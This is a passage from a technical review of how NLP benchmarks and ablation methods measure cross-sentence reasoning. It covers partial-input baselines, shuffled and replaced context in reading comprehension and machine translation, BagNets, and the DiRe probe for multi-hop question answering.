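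They applied the equivalence test, with a margin of 0.01, to an earlier experiment by Knopov with two runs per method. The two methods' scores differed by 0.006, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The test did not show equivalence, but given the variation between runs, it had only about a 3 percent chance of doing so. An 80 percent chance would have required 12 runs per method. That estimate is very uncertain, because four runs give little information about how much scores vary.

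Even many runs on one benchmark support a conclusion only about that benchmark's questions. To generalize to similar questions, researchers also need to account for random variation in which questions the benchmark contains, and they need other benchmarks to generalize to other kinds of text.

*We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) argues that changing only the seed between runs produces a small and biased selection of the models an architecture can yield. A claim about sentence-local encoders in general should therefore also hold when other settings, such as the learning rate, vary.

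### Dilution

Suppose only 5 percent of a benchmark's questions require combining sentences. Suppose also that the whole-document model solves 90 percent of these questions, the sentence-local model solves 30 percent of them, and both models solve 80 percent of the rest.

| Questions | Number | Whole-document right | Sentence-local right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require several sentences | 50 | 45 | 15 |
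| One sentence is enough | 950 | 760 | 760 |
| All | 1,000 | 805 | 775 |

The overall gap is 3 points, although the models differ by 60 points on the questions that test the ability. If q is the share of such questions, the gap is

$$G=q\,G_{\text{several}}+(1-q)\,G_{\text{one}}$$

where the two terms on the right contain the gaps within each group. When q is 5 percent, complete success on the questions that require several sentences is worth at most 5 points more than complete failure. An equivalence margin of 3 points would then be too wide to reveal much about the ability.

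The gap can even disappear. If the sentence-local model solved 790 of the 950 easier questions, instead of 760, both models would score 80.5 percent. This is plausible because a model that reads less text processes less irrelevant material, which can cause errors. In relation extraction, the model that read short sets of sentences scored five points higher than one that read whole documents.

Reporting the two groups separately solves the problem, but someone has to identify the questions that require several sentences without using the models' results. Selecting the questions that one model got wrong biases the comparison in favor of the other. In the earlier example, the sentence-local model got 300 questions wrong and the whole-document model solved 100 of them, so testing on those questions would give the whole-document model a lead of 100 to 0. The sentence-local model would lead 80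 to 0 on the questions that the whole-document model got wrong. Human labels avoid this bias, though annotators can disagree about what a question requires, as they did on HotpotQA.

### The dispute over partial-input baselines

In natural language inference, a model could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone, which led to a dispute about what such baselines prove. Part of the dispute was about low baseline scores, which researchers had taken as a sign that a dataset was difficult or well built. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) objected in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* that a dataset can contain a trivial pattern visible only in the full input.

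They showed this first with altered versions of SNLI. In one, they copied each example three times, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model sees three identical inputs with three different labels, so it can only guess. A model with the full input can read off the answer. A premise-only model could do so too, so the researchers designed a second pattern that neither half reveals. They put one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

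| Premise \ Hypothesis | B | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so one word alone gives no information about the label, just as knowing whether one door is locked does not tell you whether exactly one is. On a dataset of only these nine pairs, a model that sees one word from each pair can score at most 33 percent, while a model that sees both can score 100 percent. That 67-point gap would show that the task requires combining the two words, but not that it requires understanding what they mean. So a sentence-local model's failure on a benchmark does not prove that the benchmark tests reasoning.

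Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the original SNLI. A BERT classifier scored 70.10 percent with the hypothesis alone, 74.6 percent with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.28 percent with the full input. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added noun is "camera". Adding the noun led the model to correctly predict contradiction, probably because children in front of cameras are usually smiling in the training captions.

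The researchers report that the noun let the model solve 15 percent of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. This figure equals the net gain of 4.5 points divided by the 29.9 percent that had failed, so the model with the noun may have solved more than 15 percent of those examples and failed some that the hypothesis-only model got right. It is also debatable whether "camera" is only an artifact. The word is weak evidence about whether a child is crying, and a person might use it too, but it does not establish a contradiction. The experiment does show that a model can gain from an interaction between the two sentences without reading most of one of them.

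The researchers also point to SWAG, a benchmark whose creators selected wrong answers that fooled partial-input models and other simple classifiers. BERT, given the full input, then solved it easily. Filtering out questions that a weak baseline can answer may leave a benchmark that is hard only for weak baselines.

Srikanth and Rudinger considered baselines that succeed, and argued that a model trained on a dataset with shortcuts does not necessarily rely on them. Their RoBERTa model scored 70 percent on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with the full input. On a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, the scores were 65 and 82 percent.

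To test whether the full model used the context, they selected examples that a hypothesis-only or simple word-counting model had answered correctly. They then edited only the context to change the correct label. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which she is walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that ignored the premise would give the same label both times.

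The researchers edited 600 examples, 300 for each task. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on the edited SNLI examples, with 50 for each change of label:

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

On the other task, the model scored 75 and 76 percent for the two directions of change. These results are good evidence that it used the premise in most cases. However, when the label changed from neutral to entailment, it failed more than half the time. Workers often wrote neutral hypotheses by adding details such as a purpose, so the model may have learned to label such hypotheses neutral even when the premise supports them.

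A simple word-counting model given the full input scored only 16 and 24.3 percent on the two edited sets, so the edits did not introduce an obvious new word cue. However, the researchers had used a model of this type to select the examples, which probably lowered its score. They conclude that a model must use the context to reason about it, but that using the context is not enough to count as reasoning.

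The two papers are compatible. One argues that a dataset may have shortcuts even if a baseline fails to find them, and the other that a full model may not use the shortcuts a successful baseline finds. Neither disputes that a baseline's success shows the dataset has shortcuts.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* tested more models and tasks by replacing one part of the input with the same part of a random example. It measured how often the model switched to the label for unrelated inputs, such as "neutral", with 100 percent being the best possible result. Models trained on MultiNLI switched 47 to 82 percent of the time, while models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, switched at least 97 percent of the time. Partial-input baselines did well on both datasets, so the baselines' scores did not predict which models would ignore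 part of the input.

The same study gives an example of why a benchmark score cannot show that a model ignores context. T5-large, a pretrained language model, scored 89.3 percent on MultiNLI and switched in 71.5 percent of the tests. The researchers then trained it with additional examples of mismatched premises labeled "neutral". After that, it switched in 99.7 percent of the tests, while its MultiNLI score stayed at 89.3 percent. The earlier failures therefore did not come from a limit of the architecture. However, noticing that two sentences are unrelated is an easy use of context, which a model could manage by checking for shared words.

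GPT-3 changed in the opposite direction without any retraining. With no examples in the prompt, it switched in 92.9 percent of the MultiNLI tests. With three examples of each label, it switched in only 62.0 percent, even though more examples raised its benchmark accuracy.

A small gap may also depend on how a model produces its answer. Balepur and colleagues tested language models on graduate-level multiple-choice questions with and without the question text. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R had similar accuracy in both conditions when they answered immediately, but the gap widened noticeably when they reasoned first. Judging only by the immediate answers, someone might have concluded that these models could not make much use of the questions.

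### Construct validity

Whether a benchmark tests cross-sentence reasoning is a question of construct validity, or how well its scores support claims about the ability it is meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for large language models. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 percent presented evidence of construct validity, and the review counted even an argument that a design better reflects what users want as evidence. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most comparisons didn't include enough information to judge a gap of a few points.

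One standard check is whether benchmarks meant to measure the same ability rank models similarly and benchmarks for different abilities rank them differently. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, did this with 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Rankings on a reasoning benchmark often matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Sharing an answer format and scoring method predicted similar rankings better than being meant to measure the same ability did.

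These results do not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability. Desai and colleagues note that general ability may raise a model's scores on many benchmarks, and their analysis does not remove this effect. Two multi-hop benchmarks might likewise rank models alike because both require combining facts, because memorized knowledge helps on both, or because the same shortcut works on both. A sentence-local baseline helps to distinguish these explanations by showing how much of each score a model can get without combining sentences.

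### Testing the trained networks: BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) compared models' scores on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model has to name the object in a photograph, and then tested the trained models. They built image classifiers called BagNets, which correspond closely to additive sentence-local models. A BagNet encodes small square patches of the image separately, calculates how strongly each patch supports each class, and averages the results. It cannot use the arrangement of the patches, so a picture of five loose wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of an ordinary bicycle.

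Using 17 by 17 pixel patches from 224 by 224 pixel images, the model had the correct class among its five best guesses for 80.5 percent of the images. This matched AlexNet, a network that processes the whole image. With 33 by 33 pixel patches, the figure was 87.6 percent, compared with about 90 percent for VGG-16, a stronger network. A model can therefore classify most ImageNet images from small patches without information about how the patches fit together.

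Brendel and Bethge then asked whether standard networks work in a similar way. VGG-16's evidence for each class had a correlation of 0.88 with that of the BagNet with the largest patches. They treat this as only a first hint, because similar outputs can come from different processes. The standard networks also tended to fail on the same classes as that BagNet, but this is weak evidence too, since some classes may be hard for any method.

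A more direct test was to scramble the images in a way that roughly preserved local textures but destroyed overall shapes. VGG-16's accuracy fell from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognize. The scrambling method did not work for the deeper ResNet and DenseNet networks, so there is no comparable result for them.

The most relevant test measured interactions directly. The researchers masked separate patches of an image, first one at a time and then all together. Let ℓ(x) be the model's evidence for a class in image x, and δ_i the change that masks patch i. In an additive model, masking all the patches has the same effect as the sum of the separate effects:

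$$\ell(x)-\ell\Bigl(x+\sum_i\delta_i\Bigr)=\sum_i\bigl(\ell(x)-\ell(x+\delta_i)\bigr)$$

This holds exactly for a BagNet if the masked patches are far enough apart. For the other networks, the researchers calculated the correlation between the two sides across images. They used the evidence before its conversion into probabilities, so the conversion could not create the apparent interactions described earlier. VGG-16 showed few interactions between parts of the image more than 30 pixels apart, while deeper and more accurate networks showed more.

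The researchers also used BagNets to find the most important parts of each image and masked 100 small patches there. When the 17-pixel BagNet chose the patches, the average probability each network assigned to its original top class fell to 0.15 for VGG-16, 0.26 for ResNet-50, 0.33 for DenseNet-169 and 0.37 for ResNet-152. Masking these patches had a larger effect than masking those chosen by four standard methods with full access to each network's internal calculations. All the networks thus relied partly on the same local features as BagNets, but the deeper ones remained more confident when those features were masked.

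Brendel and Bethge suggest that modern networks improved on older patch-based methods mostly through better fine-tuning, rather than a different way of making decisions. Their tests support this well for VGG-16 but less well for the deeper networks, because the masking test showed stronger interactions there. The benchmark scores had shown only that most of ImageNet does not require such interactions.

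## Shuffling, replacing and removing the surrounding text

Sentence-local and whole-document models differ in architecture as well as in the text they can use, so architecture may explain part of the gap between their scores. In another kind of test, researchers keep the architecture fixed, shuffle the text around the evidence, replace it with unrelated text or delete it, and measure how far the score falls.

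### What each change destroys

| Change | What it destroys | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | Order, and links between neighbors such as "it" or "then" | Every sentence, so nearly every fact |
| Shuffle the words in each sentence | Grammar, including who did what to whom | The words of each sentence |
| Replace the context | What the context says | Its approximate length, and the part of the network that processes it |
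| Delete the context | What the context says, and its length | Only the remaining text |

In the folder text, one sentence states which folder holds the contract and the other states where each folder went. Swapping the two sentences leaves the answer unchanged. Replacing the first with a sentence about the weather makes the question unanswerable but keeps the text about the same length. Deleting it also makes the question unanswerable, but shortens the text, which can change a model's score for unrelated reasons.

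If researchers change the surrounding text only in the test set, the score may fall because the input is so unlike the model's training data. If they also train on changed texts, the model can adapt, and its score better measures how much useful information is left, but the result then describes a new model rather than the original.

### Why indifference to order is not separate processing

If a model's score hardly changes when its sentences are in random order, it is tempting to conclude that the model processes them separately. This does not follow, because a function can ignore the order of its inputs and still depend on their combination. In the example of the two doors, where a and b are 1 for a locked door and 0 for an unlocked one, the answer to "Is exactly one locked?" is

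$$a+b-2ab$$

Swapping a and b does not change the result, but the product ab is an interaction that no additive model can reproduce. The Deep Sets models described earlier can compute this function even though they ignore order by design.

A drop in score after shuffling doesn't prove that a model reasons across sentences, either. Kedzie and colleagues' summarization model lost several points when they trained it on shuffled news articles, but a model can use a sentence's position as a cue without relating that sentence to any other.

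### Twelve skills and twelve changes

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) tested ten benchmarks this way in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*. They listed twelve skills that a question might require and matched each with an ablation, a change that removes the information the skill depends on. They trained a large BERT model on the original texts and tested it on the changed ones, except in the vocabulary test, where they also trained it on changed texts. The last column shows how much of the original score remained, averaged over the ten benchmarks.

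| Skill | Change | SQuAD F1 | HotpotQA F1 | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (None) | None | 91.5 | 63.6 | 100% |
| Understanding the question | Keep only words like "who" and "how" | 15.2 | 15.0 | 53.2% |
| Recognizing content words | Drop them from the text | 17.4 | 7.8 | 51.4% |
| Recognizing function words | Drop them from the text | 80.7 | 56.2 | 89.2% |
| Knowing the vocabulary | Replace words with part-of-speech tags and numbers | 61.2 | 16.8 | 47.4% |
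| Attending to the whole text | Keep only the sentences most similar to the question | 68.5 | 16.9 | 69.6% |
| Using word order | Shuffle all the words | 35.9 | 23.6 | 61.6% |
| Grasping how a sentence is composed | Shuffle the words in each sentence | 62.1 | 43.1 | 78.5% |
| Relating sentences to each other | Shuffle the sentences | 90.3 | 53.7 | 95.4% |
| Arithmetic | Replace numbers with random ones | 89.5 | 60.0 | 97.2% |
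| Logic | Drop words like "not" and "every" | 91.0 | 62.1 | 98.7% |
| Resolving pronouns | Drop the pronouns | 91.2 | 63.4 | 99.1% |
| Causal reasoning | Drop words like "because" | 91.2 | 63.3 | 99.6% |

Let f(x) be the model's answer to question x, y the correct answer, and σ the change. The researchers' rule is that if

$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(\sigma(x))=y$$

then the question is solvable without the skill that σ targets. One successful model is enough for this conclusion, because it shows that a way of solving the question without the skill exists. A failure does not prove the opposite, since another model might succeed where BERT failed. The same asymmetry applies to a sentence-local baseline.

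A model can also answer correctly by chance. When the researchers deleted every word of the questions in SQuAD 2.0, the model still scored 50.1 because it always replied that there was no answer, which is correct for about half the questions.

A reader may also be able to restore what the change removed. Sugawara and colleagues checked this by hand for four of the changes, using 20 questions each from SQuAD and RACE, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. They found no question that depended on information a reader could restore. But they did not check shuffled sentences, whose order is often easy to recover from dates or words like "later", so the 95.4 percent does not show that order is irrelevant to the answers. That average also includes SWAG, where the context is a single sentence and shuffling changes nothing. Without SWAG, the average is 94.9 percent.

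Shuffling sentences lowered scores most on HotpotQA, but order itself may not be the main reason. Shuffling mixes sentences from ten paragraphs, so "It was established in 1991" may no longer follow the sentence that names the reserve. The texts also average about 1,200 tokens, and this BERT could process only 512 at a time, so shuffling can move two sentences that were close together into different windows.

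A shuffled score means more when compared with the score for no text at all:

| Benchmark | Normal text | Shuffled sentences | No text | Share of the text's benefit lost by shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 87.8% | 82.5% | 32.5% | 10% |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 75.6% | 61.7% | 15% |
| ARC | 52.7% | 50.3% | 40.3% | 19% |

On ARC, shuffling lowers the score by less than 5 percent. But the model can answer many questions without the text, so this drop is almost a fifth of what the text adds to the score.

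### Training on damaged text

Sugawara and colleagues also retrained BERT on texts with three of the other changes. When the words within each sentence were shuffled, retraining raised its HotpotQA score from 43.1 to 66.8, above the 63.6 it got on normal text. Averaged over all the benchmarks, it kept 91.8 percent of its original score with retraining and 78.5 percent without. Much of the drop without retraining therefore seems to reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

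However, the shuffling method may have given the retrained model a new cue. To keep the correct answers intact, the researchers cut the text into pieces as long as the answer and shuffled the pieces. A model trained on such texts could learn that answers begin and end where the text breaks. Retraining did help much more on the five benchmarks where the model marks an answer in the text (12 to 24 points) than on the five multiple-choice ones (at most 4.4), although the multiple-choice scores had also fallen less.

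In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared shuffling with deletion. They trained BERT either on passages with all the words shuffled or without passages, then tested it on normal passages.

| Benchmark | Normal training | Words shuffled | Passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCScript | 87.7% | 86.5% | 76.8% |
| RACE, easier part | 75.6% | 63.2% | 48.1% |
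| DREAM | 62.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% |

Training on passages with shuffled words preserved 89 percent of the passages' benefit on MCScript, 55 percent on RACE and 23 percent on DREAM. A model can learn little about how sentences relate to each other from shuffled passages, so most of the benefit on MCScript probably comes from matching keywords. DREAM, a dialogue benchmark, seems to require more than keyword matching.

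### Context in machine translation

Replacement has been especially informative in machine translation. A translator sometimes needs earlier sentences. For example, the German for "it" can be "er", "sie" or "es", depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. Some translation systems therefore have a second encoder for the preceding text. These systems often score higher on BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

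To test whether the preceding text was responsible, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, trained the same two-encoder design with the real previous sentence, random words, or one fixed sentence every time. They also trained a single-encoder system with random numbers (Gaussian noise) added to the encoder's output. The table shows BLEU for weak and strong dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training to keep it from fitting the training data too closely.

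| Training | Chinese–English, weak dropout | Chinese–English, strong dropout | English–German, weak dropout | English–German, strong dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second encoder | 18.0 | 19.7 | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| Previous sentence | 19.4 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| Random words | 19.4 | 20.1 | 29.6 | 31.1 |
| Fixed sentence | 19.4 | 20.0 | 29.5 | 31.1 |
| Gaussian noise | – | 19.9 | – | 30.9 |

With weak dropout, the real previous sentence seems to add 1.4 BLEU points in Chinese–English translation, but random words add just as much. With strong dropout, the benefit of the real sentence nearly disappears. Li and colleagues concluded that the second encoder mainly adds noise, which prevents overfitting much as dropout does. As further evidence, they switched off the second encoder in trained English–German systems. BLEU stayed at 31.0 in one design and rose from 30.7 to 31.1 in the other.

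These results are strong evidence that the BLEU gains did not come from the content of the previous sentence. They are weaker evidence that the systems never used that content, because few words in a translation depend on an earlier sentence and BLEU averages over all the words.

Rikters and Nakazawa (2021) replied in *Revisiting Context Choices for Context-aware Machine Translation* that correct context does matter. They studied Japanese and English conversations because Japanese speakers often leave out pronouns that a translator has to infer.

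| Input to the second encoder | Japanese to English | English to Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| (No second encoder) | 12.35 | 11.86 |
| Empty lines | 15.31 | 14.00 |
| Random sentences from another corpus | 16.56 | 14.43 |
| Random sentences from the same corpus | 17.65 | 15.18 |
| Up to three preceding sentences | 17.96 | 15.26 |

For translation into English, the system with real context scores 5.6 points higher than the one without a second encoder. Of this gain, 3.0 points come from adding the encoder, 1.3 from giving it any text, 1.1 from taking that text from similar conversations, and only 0.3 from using the correct sentences. In the other direction, using the correct sentences adds 0.08 points. Both gains from the correct sentences are well within the margins of error, which are between 0.8 and 1.0 points for most of these scores.

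People who compared 400 translations into English preferred the system given real context in 131 cases and the one given empty lines in 48, and judged the rest to be ties. This supports the claim that the surrounding text matters, but the evaluators did not compare real context with random sentences from the same corpus, so it is unclear how much the right content helps.

### Is the second encoder only a source of noise?

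*A Case Study on Context Encoding* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2023) questioned the noise explanation because it relied on BLEU. The researchers trained English–German systems with either the previous two sentences or two random ones as context. They then tested the systems on ContraPro, where a system has to rate a translation with the correct German pronoun above versions with wrong ones. Both systems chose correctly 46 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They concluded that a system can learn to use context even from random sentences, so the second encoder may not be producing noise.

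Their detailed results suggest another possible explanation for the equal scores, which is that neither system used the context much. Both systems strongly favored "es", getting it right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 20 percent for "er". When the noun was in the previous sentence, both were right only 36 percent of the time, close to chance. They did much better (62 and 68 percent) when the noun was more than three sentences back. The test gave them only the previous two sentences, so they must have relied on something other than the noun.

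In another test, they gave each system the sentence it was translating as context. On news, BLEU fell from 22.9 to 16.9 for the system trained on real context and from 22.7 to 14.1 for the one trained on random context, so the second encoder's input can strongly affect the translation. But BLEU fell more for the system that never had relevant context in training, so a strong effect does not show that a system extracts useful information from context.

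A year later, the same group came closer to Li and colleagues' view. In *A Case Study on Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation with Multi-Task Learning* (2024), they trained systems both to translate a sentence and to reconstruct it from its context. The reconstructions scored between 1.2 and 4.9 BLEU, which they took as a sign that the encoded context was mostly noise. This is weak evidence, because neighboring sentences rarely determine what a sentence says, so even a perfect encoder would fail at the task. They also suggest that the available translation data may seldom require context, which would explain why the correct context sentences help so little, regardless of what the encoder can do.

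### Large language models

Large language models can translate with context without a second encoder or further training, so researchers can replace the context at test time without changing the model. In *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, Mohammed and Niculae (2024) gave nine such models the five preceding sentences and their correct translations. EuroLLM-9B scored 30.8 BLEU from English to German with this context, 28.8 with sentence pairs from another document, 27.9 with random tokens and 28.6 with no context. The correct content therefore added about 2 points, much more than in Rikters and Nakazawa's systems.

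Replacing the surrounding text with random tokens can overstate how much a model relies on context. Llama-2 7B's score fell from 22.0 to 1.5 with random tokens but only to 21.3 with sentences from another document, so most of the drop with random tokens came from the strange input rather than the missing context.

EuroLLM's gain does not seem to come from pronouns. On ContraPro, it chose the right pronoun 51.4 percent of the time with context and 54.7 percent without. Correct context may instead help with vocabulary, since it shows how the earlier sentences were translated. Mohammed and Niculae also replaced only the noun a pronoun refers to with one of a different gender. A model that always followed the noun would get nearly every pronoun wrong. The nine models' accuracy fell by only 2.7 to 7.1 points, which suggests that they rarely relied on the noun.

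### Shuffled reasoning and shuffled discussions

In May 2026, Chen, Liao and colleagues applied shuffling to text that models write themselves (*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*). They had three reasoning models solve problems step by step, shuffled the lines of each solution, and made the model that wrote it give a final answer immediately. The table shows accuracy before and after shuffling.

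| Model | Competition math | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 78.0% → 78.0% | 55.9% → 46.3% | 58.1% → 55.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 91.3% → 90.9% | 50.3% → 43.4% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 63.5% → 61.0% | 78.8% → 78.8% |

The paper's summary reports a loss of less than 0.5 points, but two models lost 7 and 10 points on programming. A program's meaning depends on the order of its lines, so a model may not be able to copy working code from a shuffled draft.

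In math, the order of the lines may make no difference because the solution usually already states the answer, sometimes several times, so a model only has to find one line that contains it. To test this, the researchers masked the correct answer wherever it appeared, and GPT-OSS scored 73.3 percent with the lines in order and 71.3 percent with them shuffled. But one line may still be enough after masking. A solution in the paper contains the line "Thus the required sum is 21+49 = 70", and a model can still do the addition if the 70 is masked. The result is compatible both with a model that combines many lines in any order and with one that uses a single line. It also doesn't show whether models could have produced the reasoning out of order, because they only had to extract an answer from finished reasoning.

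Order seems to matter more in *LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,462 multiple-choice questions about online discussions with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. Eighteen language models averaged 43.9 percent with the full discussion, 40.4 percent with its comments shuffled, 38.0 percent with only the question, and 31.5 percent with only the answer options. Five human readers averaged 72.4 percent.

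Shuffling lowers scores by 3.5 points, which is more than half of the 5.9 points that the full discussion adds to what models score from the question alone. This comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues ran the shortcut tests on samples of the questions and the full-discussion test on all of them. The averages also combine weak and strong models, and the strong ones probably gain more from the discussion.

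Some questions are about order, such as those asking at which comment in a chain of replies the conversation permanently moves away from its opening topic. To answer, a model has to compare the comments and know their sequence, so shuffling can make it fail even if it is good at combining what the comments say. The 3.5-point drop is an average over six question types, including this one, so it does not show how much of the loss comes from this type.

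## How much of a trained model's score needs connected facts

Shuffling or replacing text shows how much a score depends on the context, but not whether the model connected one fact with another. Two methods test this more directly on a trained model. The DiRe probe, short for "disconnected reasoning", removes the supporting facts in turn and checks whether the model can still find the answer. EMAP, designed for models that combine images and text, removes the interactions between the two from a model's outputs and checks how many answers stay correct.

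### The DiRe condition

By 2019, single-paragraph models could answer many HotpotQA questions without connecting paragraphs. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) asked how much existing models use disconnected reasoning, which they define as reaching the answer by trivially combining outputs from subsets of the text, none of which holds all the supporting facts.

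The DiRe test for disconnected reasoning splits a question's supporting facts into two groups and runs the model twice, each time on the text without one of the groups. If a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the right result, the model meets the DiRe condition on that question. The combination is the answer with the higher confidence or, when the model has to mark the supporting facts, the union of the facts marked in the two runs. No information passes between the runs, so a fact in one group cannot affect how the model uses a fact in the other.

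A question with n supporting facts can be split into two groups of facts in 2^(n−1) − 1 ways, so two facts allow only one split. The model meets the condition if any split works. Every split needs testing because a model may connect two of three facts and find the third separately, and only a split that keeps the connected pair together can reveal this.

Let m_i be the model's score on question i with the full text, and p_i the score of the combined output. Over N questions, the part of the score that the model can get by disconnected reasoning is

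$$\text{DiRe}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min(m_i,p_i)$$

Taking the minimum for each question gives a model no credit for answers that are right only after a deletion. Trivedi and colleagues attribute the rest of the original score to combining facts.

In their example, the question is which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and the other says that India became independent that year. Suppose a model gives these answers (the confidences are invented):

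| Text | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | India | 0.95 |
| Without the Cold War fact | India | 0.80 |
| Without the India fact | Korea | 0.30 |

The combined answer is India, because 0.80 is higher than 0.30. The original answer was also right, so the minimum is 1 and the question counts as disconnected. The shortcut works because the text mentions only one country's independence. If the text also said that Ghana became independent in 1957, the model would need the date of the Cold War to choose between the two countries. Without that date it might answer Ghana, which would make the minimum 0, and the question would count toward combining facts.

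### Results on HotpotQA

Trivedi and colleagues treated each gold paragraph in HotpotQA as one supporting fact, so their probe tests for connections between paragraphs but not between sentences within a paragraph. They applied it to XLNet, a pretrained transformer that processed all ten paragraphs together, and to their own version of the recurrent baseline from the original HotpotQA study.

XLNet scored 71.9 F1 for its answers. It kept 54.4 of those points under the probe, so the other 17.5 came from combining facts from both paragraphs. The recurrent model scored 60.2, with roughly the same number of points from combining facts, so almost all of XLNet's 12-point lead came from points that did not require it. When the models also had to identify the supporting paragraphs, XLNet led by 14 points, but only 3 of them came from combining facts.

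The researchers tested whether the model failed on the reduced texts only because they were unfamiliar. They ran the probe without further training, after fine-tuning on 1 percent of the reduced texts, and after fine-tuning on 5 percent. This small amount of training should let a model get used to the new format without changing much else. If unfamiliarity had caused many of the failures, fine-tuning should have raised the scores on the reduced texts. The results differed only marginally, which is good evidence against that explanation. The figures above are averages across the three conditions.

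A version of XLNet that reads one paragraph at a time, and so cannot connect paragraphs, scored almost the same under the probe as it normally does, as it should. However, the design of the probe nearly guarantees this. Each paragraph appears in at least one of the two runs, and this model scores a paragraph the same way whatever else is in the text, so the paragraph with the highest score in the full text also has the highest score across the two runs. The check confirms that the probe catches a model that never connects paragraphs, but testing whether it gives the right result for a model that does would require a model known to connect them.

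The single-paragraph XLNet in the same experiment scored 67.4 F1, 4.5 points below the full model, but by the probe's estimate, 17.5 points of the full model's score come from combining facts. These figures can both be right. The full model may need both paragraphs for some questions that the single-paragraph model answers from one. The models may also succeed on different questions, with the full model gaining up to 17.5 points on some and losing 13 on others. Either way, the 4.5-point gap underestimates how much the full model depends on both paragraphs, at least by the probe's standard.

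Finally, the researchers trained XLNet on the reduced texts to estimate how much of HotpotQA a model can solve by disconnected reasoning. It scored 59.8 F1 for answers and 91.2 for identifying the supporting paragraphs. They describe such scores as upper estimates, but a disconnected model can do better on answers, since the single-paragraph model scored 67.4.

### Why the estimate may be wrong

The main problem is that a model may connect two facts when both are present and still guess correctly when one is missing. Suppose a model always uses both sentences of the two-city folder text when it has them. Without the sentence about what the folders hold, it has to guess between Porto and Braga. Without the sentence about where they went, it has no city to name and should have low confidence. The combined answer is right about half the time, so the probe would attribute half of the model's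 correct answers to disconnected reasoning, even though the model connected the sentences every time.

XLNet can therefore get 54.4 points without connecting the paragraphs, though it may not actually get them that way. The risk from guessing is highest for yes-or-no questions and for questions with many supporting facts. Four facts can be split in seven ways, and a lucky combination on any one split is enough.

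Knowledge from pretraining biases the estimate in the same direction. A model that has already learned that the Cold War started in 1947 can use that date to find India in the remaining text. It has connected two facts, but the question counts as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe unfairly penalizes such a model.

Barati, Ghafouri and Minaei-Bidgoli (2026), in *XHotpotQA*, a version of HotpotQA with paragraphs in 24 languages, point out that for this reason the need for a fact depends on the model. They measure it for one model and one question as

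$$N_h=\mathbf{1}[\text{right with all facts}]-\mathbf{1}[\text{right without fact }h]$$

where each bracketed term is 1 if true and 0 if not. The average of N_h is simply the drop in accuracy. Unlike the DiRe score, it also includes questions that the model gets right only after the deletion, which count as −1 and can hide some of the dependence on the deleted fact.

Removing all the documents is one way to check for memorized answers. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that this reduced the accuracy of several language models on MuSiQue to almost zero, and concludes that the models rely on the documents. That conclusion is stronger than the result supports. On the study's other benchmark, most models chose "Unanswerable" when the documents were missing. A model that has memorized the answer might do the same because no document supports it, but still use the memorized answer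 when some of the documents are present. As described earlier, GPT-4o answered 27 percent of MuSiQue questions without passages.

The probe also depends on complete annotations. If an unmarked paragraph repeats a supporting fact, deleting the marked one does not remove the information. For example, one question asks which genre Dusty Drake and Joe Diffie both sing. After Diffie's own paragraph is deleted, a paragraph about one of his songs still describes him as a country music artist. A model could then compare the two singers properly and still count as disconnected. Trivedi and colleagues had crowd workers check one random distractor for each of 115 questions, and two of these distractors could replace a supporting paragraph. At that rate, about 13 percent of questions would have at least one such paragraph among their eight distractors, though this estimate is very uncertain because it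 rests on two cases.

### Traces of the deletion

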